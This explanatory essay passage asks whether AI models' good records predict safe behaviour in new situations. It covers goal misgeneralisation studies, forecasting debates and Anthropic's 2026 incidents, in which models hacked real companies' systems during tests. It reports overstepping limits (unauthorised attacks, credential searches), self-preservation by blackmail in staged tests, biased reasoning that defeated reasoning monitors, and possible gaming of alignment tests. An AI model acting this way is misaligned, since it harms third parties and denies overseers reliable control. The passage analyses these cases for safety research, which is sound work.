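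If they are right, the agent did not choose the wall over the coin, and may not even have been able to go to the coin on purpose. The experiment still shows that training produced the wrong behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent would do if it understood both possibilities. Shah and colleagues try to allow for this by counting a case as goal misgeneralisation only if a little extra training would have let the agent pursue the intended goal.

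Another way to see what an agent has learned is to train one whose rules people can read. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent learned to cross a small grid in which the lava and the goal were always in the same places. It solved the grid perfectly, but its rules showed that it had not learned to look for the goal.

Recent studies have found similar confusions in less artificial systems. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes robots that can carry out the task they associate with a camera angle instead of the one they were told to do. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that language-model agents rewarded only for their final answers learned to use certain tools in response to irrelevant cues. These are still research systems, but the problem arose without anyone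 arranging the training to produce it, such as by putting all the cheese in one corner.

The same studies show that agents can carry the intended goal into new settings. The system in the robot study learned to predict how a task would unfold in a form that depends less on the scene's appearance. Its performance dropped much less than that of comparable systems when the camera or lighting changed. Armstrong and colleagues' coin-seeking agent explored 50 levels where the coins had been moved, received no reward, and produced two candidates for the intended goal. A person picked the right one, and the agent then trained itself to pursue it.

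In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a robot arm had to learn that its distance from a laptop was what mattered. Corrections to the arm's movements were not enough, because every model tested linked them to the laptop's starting position. When the training included moving the laptop away, a model that tracked how objects relate to each other learned roughly the right rule.

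All these remedies require that someone can create, or at least recognise, an informative situation before it matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that their level-editing program could teach the true goal even when the original training contained no distinguishing levels, but only if its edits could create them. Moving cheese around a maze is much easier than giving an agent a realistic chance to do something that no agent has yet been able to do.

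## Language models given real options

Language models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude have a much longer and more varied record than any maze-running agent has. They answer questions and write code for very many people, and mostly do what those people intend. Researchers have argued for years about what this record implies for more capable models.

### Models that follow instructions

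Matthew Barnett, who writes about forecasting AI, argued when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best-known model that the good behaviour of language models should cause a significant shift towards thinking alignment easier than it had seemed. He recalled that around 2015 many people had expected it to be hard to build a general AI that follows human values, and he considered the language models available when he wrote to be weak general AIs that did so. He didn't claim that alignment was solved, and accepted that methods that worked on GPT-4 might fail on a superintelligence.

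A common reply was that nobody had doubted an AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. Barnett said he was talking about what the models do, which is carry out the user's instructions and let people shut them down. They can explain what an off switch is without developing any drive to avoid being shut down.

One critic answered that pessimists had predicted good behaviour from weak systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described AI that looks safer as it gets smarter, until it becomes smart enough to be dangerous. Barnett objected that this applies only to models that are pretending to be good while they wait for power, and he did not believe that current models were. The critic pointed out that Bostrom had also described an AI that isn't pretending. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and at first it can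 do this only by being helpful. Later it has other options, and it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the same goal more reliably.

An example with invented numbers shows how far the record supports each side. Suppose a forecaster starts with four equally likely hypotheses about a model's goals: they are what its makers intended, they are slightly wrong but harmless until new options arrive, they are wrong and the model hides it, or they are obviously wrong from the start. Good behaviour rules out the last hypothesis, so the probability of the first rises from 25 to 33 percent. If the forecaster also becomes convinced that the model isn't pretending, it rises to 50 percent. Barnett is therefore right that the record should make people more hopeful. But the probability that the goals are slightly wrong has also risen to 50 percent, and more good behaviour of the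 same kind can't show which of the two remaining hypotheses is true.

The critic accepted part of Barnett's case and had become more hopeful, because AI had gained knowledge of the world before the ability to act independently, which gave researchers more time to study it. But the critic still put the chance of disaster above 50 percent, because the models were only "a tiny bit agentic" and nobody had yet trained them to pursue long-term goals. Barnett predicted that over the next few years, with 10 to 1,000 times as much computing power, models would become much more agentic and would still accept correction about as readily. The critic suspected that their views would not lead to different predictions until it was too late to matter.

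### Byrnes and the shift that has not happened

A commenter on Byrnes's review of the sharp left turn debate was optimistic for a different reason. The commenter expected that progress would probably be gradual, so developers could learn from each generation of models and fix what they had missed before building the next. The commenter cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that training computation rises with the 20th power of the desired accuracy. At that rate, halving a model's errors takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. If each model is only about 10 percent more capable than the last, alignment methods that work on one should usually work on the next.

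This requires only that developers notice and correct problems faster than new ones arise, not that today's models have exactly the right goals. The commenter conceded that better algorithms, or AIs that improve AI, could make progress much faster. Developers must also be able to tell how capable each generation is. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that this is becoming harder. They measured the abilities most useful for AI research.

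Byrnes suspected the commenter of reasoning that because there had been no sharp left turn yet, there never would be one. He admitted that this summary was uncharitable, and the commenter replied that their point was about speed. But Byrnes did not think gradual growth in computing power addressed his worry either.

Byrnes thinks the sharp left turn begins when an AI can keep learning by itself without limit. To do so, it must come up with ideas, select the ones that make sense, and build on them permanently. A person who realises that a belief is mistaken can discard it for good, and scientists leave discredited theories out of the next textbook. Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that language models could learn in this way only within the limited text they were working on, or when developers trained them again.

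He compared this with human history. People today have much the same brains as people 100,000 years ago, yet they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them better brains or new training data. Language models had improved only because humans kept supplying the equivalents. He likened even AIs that did AI research in the usual way to early humans breeding more intelligent children. Pope, who attributes the speed of humans' break from ancestral patterns to a peculiarity of evolution, would give this precedent less weight.

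Byrnes expects an AI that learns like this to keep changing its own concepts, ideas and options. Optimists think an obedient AI will also obey in new situations. Byrnes asks whether its obedience will survive the changes, and holds that observing today's models cannot settle this. If he is right, the models' good behaviour is equally likely whether or not obedience would survive, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 on the question he cares about most.

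The obvious objection is that this makes his fear hard to test. However well a model behaves, he can say the decisive shift hasn't happened yet. Barnett had similarly complained that if someone builds a useful AI that accepts correction, a pessimist can always say it isn't the kind of AI they were worried about.

Part of this objection does not apply to Byrnes, because he named the relevant ability in advance. He also thought the shift would probably take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. Researchers could then check whether systems that had begun to teach themselves new fields stayed obedient. If several did, he would have less reason to worry. The commenter would be surprised if a sharp left turn came without any warning in a world of continuous progress. Byrnes's account allows for a warning, though he cynically expected people to waste the time it gave them.

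### The incidents of 2026

Models can gain new options without teaching themselves new fields. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests. It analysed the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September.

The tests were standard hacking exercises built by an outside partner. Each model received a fictional story, a target computer and the task of finding a secret piece of information on it. The instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits. But a configuration mistake had left the exercises connected to the real internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public versions.

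The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In a properly sealed exercise, a model can't reach other people's systems, so it leaves them alone whether or not it would interfere with them given access. These exercises were mistakenly not sealed properly, which gave the models an opportunity to reach those systems.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. However, 98 percent of the records showed no sign of internet access, and most of the rest probably gave the model no reason to attack anyone. When Anthropic later built a simulated copy of the worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time.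 An agent that gets very few opportunities to misbehave can therefore take most of them and still have an almost spotless record.

The models behaved differently once they were online. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, and hardly ever questioned this. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real or a copy, and wrongly decided it was a copy. It later realised its mistake and stopped. That may have been luck, because when researchers restarted it from points in the same record, it usually carried on.

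Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, worried Anthropic most. When the researchers showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79 percent of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1 percent of its steps.

The researchers also restarted Mythos 5 partway through and changed what it saw. At one point, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the internet was or might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. When they told it unambiguously that the system was real, it always abandoned its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder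 to stay within the exercise stopped it 90 percent of the time when given immediately before its next step, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three steps since the reminder.

When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) in July, it regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now identified the faults as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks, worked together or tried to evade oversight.

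A separate case makes it harder to blame all of this behaviour on a configuration mistake, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model again took a series of unauthorised actions.

### New behaviour or old recklessness

One reading is that a new option exposed new behaviour. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not led it to expect anything this severe, but some of the models attacked outsiders when they had a real chance to. A forecaster who had relied on the lack of earlier attacks would have been wrong because, as critics of such records argue, past behaviour doesn't show what a system will do when it gets a new option.

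Anthropic instead reads the incidents as a severe form of faults it had already seen. In an earlier test, Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices for a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details to get a task done. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues also found bad behaviour in staged situations. They reported that models would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, and a year later described models that secretly changed code or helped users to commit fraud.

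The record was clean only for someone who looked at real-world harm and ignored the tests. But precedents are easy to find after the event, because almost any failure will resemble something in a long list of earlier ones. Anthropic had the same list before the incidents and did not expect anything so serious. A forecaster could have learned from the earlier tests what kind of failure to look for, but not how often it would occur or how far a model would go.

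Mythos 5 also behaved badly in the simulated copy, which supports Anthropic's reading. The recklessness did not depend on the real internet, and the company could have found it earlier with the right test. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. This was like never moving the coin in CoinRun, and testers need some imagination to work out which feature of a test to change.

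The copy is less useful for judging whether newer models are safer. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The test might not distinguish a model that attacks only what it correctly recognises as a dummy, which may be harmless, from one that persuades itself that real systems are dummies, which is dangerous. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models have improved because of better training or because they notice when someone is testing them.

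The incidents can also support the commenter who expected gradual progress. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that the incidents fit a continuous picture of AI, because the bad behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. This supports learning from each generation, but only if people keep noticing such behaviour. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning made it appear that nothing real was at stake.

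Barnett's prediction has been partly tested, with mixed results. Models did become much more agentic, and none of them resisted being switched off in these four incidents. One attacked outsiders only after it had tried to abandon its task and couldn't. But few people would say that these models did what their testers intended. A model that always accepts correction can still do a great deal of damage if nobody corrects it for 30 hours.

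### Safe because of limited ability

A month before it published this analysis, Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that experience with earlier models makes it unlikely that the new ones have severe hidden faults that affect their behaviour everywhere. It also based its case on tests of the new models, details of how it trained them, and experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour. It acknowledged, among other limitations, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

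Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

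If they are right, the absence of catastrophes so far is poor evidence about stronger models, because a weak model would probably fail to cause one even if it tried. Suppose a model with bad goals would try to cause a catastrophe once a year, but would succeed only 1 percent of the time. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 1 if the model's goals are good and 0.99 if they are bad, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.01. If the model were capable enough to succeed half the time, the ratio would be 2.

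The next generation of models also loses some of the protection that kept the last one safe. Norton's 100-year-old woman has a long record of waking up each morning, but because her health is failing, her chance of waking again falls as that record grows. A series of safe models could be similar if each was safe mostly because of what it couldn't do.

Observers can also look for failed attempts to cause a catastrophe. A weak model with bad goals might make clumsy attempts and get caught, so the absence of attempts is better evidence against bad goals than the absence of successes. This evidence is strongest for models that misjudge their chances. A model that can tell it would fail has a reason to behave well until it expects to succeed, so restraint becomes less informative as models get better at judging their chances.

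The limits on models' abilities may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

Better tests could replace some of the evidence lost as models become more capable, but the tests also have problems. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models better behaved or only taught them to do well on those tests.

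### How far alignment training carries over

Researchers can study this directly by training a model in one kind of situation and testing it in another. In a hypothetical test, models face dilemmas where they could misbehave. One model has been trained to advise people who face ethical dilemmas, and another has been trained on cases like those in the test. Both behave well.

The scores suggest that both methods worked, but the model that practised on similar cases may have learned little beyond how to do well on that test, which is Cotra's worry. The model that learned to advise others had to apply its lessons in a different role, so its score is better evidence that it learned something general. A further test unlike either kind of training could show whether the two models differ.

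Ordinary use also provides some evidence. Carlsmith argues that training can hardly cover the full variety of real requests, so the mostly reliable behaviour of models in use suggests that their training carries over to at least somewhat unfamiliar situations. But most of those requests probably give a model little opportunity to do serious harm.

In the analysis of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. Signs of it appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as that training went on. When researchers added more exercises designed to teach good behaviour, biased reasoning fell on a test they had kept out of training. The company thinks the added exercises may explain part of the improvement in its newest models.

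This kind of evidence comes from models that face new situations while their abilities stay roughly the same. Byrnes asks what happens when a model's abilities, concepts and options change together. Good results make it more plausible that training can teach something general, which would matter in his scenario too, but they aren't a test of that scenario.

### Safe behaviour from unfamiliar motives

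In a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith argues that a model might still behave safely in new situations even if training never gives it the motives its makers intended. He finds it quite plausible that today's methods will produce AIs with strange motives, but he doesn't think this alone makes disaster inevitable.

Carlsmith's main analogy is with programs that classify pictures. Some can be fooled by images that would fool no human, so they evidently don't recognise cats as people do, but they still classify most new photographs of cats correctly. He similarly imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI would be dangerous only if one of those cases came up and the difference led it to do something catastrophic. Two honest people may also disagree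 about strange hypothetical cases, and we can still trust both in most real ones.

How much error in an AI's motives is tolerable depends on what the motives are for. Carlsmith accepts that an AI that shaped the whole future around slightly wrong values might produce a world humans would find worthless. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse certain actions, such as lying or resisting shutdown. An AI like this only has to recognise forbidden actions, which is more like recognising a cat in a photograph than designing the perfect cat.

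Another commenter under Byrnes's review gave a related reason for hope. Human drives respond to simple sensations, so a sweetener can satisfy the desire for sugar, but a goal built from a concept such as honesty might carry over to new situations much better. Carlsmith adds that language models learn such concepts early in training, from human writing.

The analogy is weakest when an AI is working hard towards a goal. An AI that wants to finish a task may find whichever plan its own rules fail to forbid, whereas photographs of cats aren't selected to exploit the classifier's mistakes. If a rule wrongly permits one harmful plan in 1,000, an AI that considers 1,000 independent plans has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, while an AI that considers a single plan will rarely do so. Carlsmith recognises this problem, and also that a rule may carry too little weight to restrain the AI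 when it matters. Mythos 5 may be an example of the second problem, since a reminder of the limits usually stopped it at first but became much less effective within three steps.

Carlsmith also says that people who worry about alignment often count bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence for their view, but don't count good behaviour as evidence against it. If both count, the incidents of 2026 should make people more worried, and every time a model could have done something similar and didn't should make them less worried. Those occasions are hard to find among hundreds of millions of records.

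Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how unfamiliar the situations will be. They argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face conditions unlike its training because it would have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid this by increasing an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then training and testing it thoroughly at its new level. At some point the AI would still have dangerous options for the first time, but it wouldn't have to become more intelligent at the same moment.

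He still warns that an AI might deliberately behave well in tests to mislead its makers, which no picture classifier does, and that a mistake by a powerful AI could be far worse than a mislabelled picture. He calls it extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives in AIs smarter than humans, and wants developers to use early AIs to find a better method before they have to depend on such motives. His plan also requires developers to control when an AI first gets a dangerous option. In the four incidents that Anthropic analysed, the models got such an option by mistake, and the company found out only when it searched the records afterwards.
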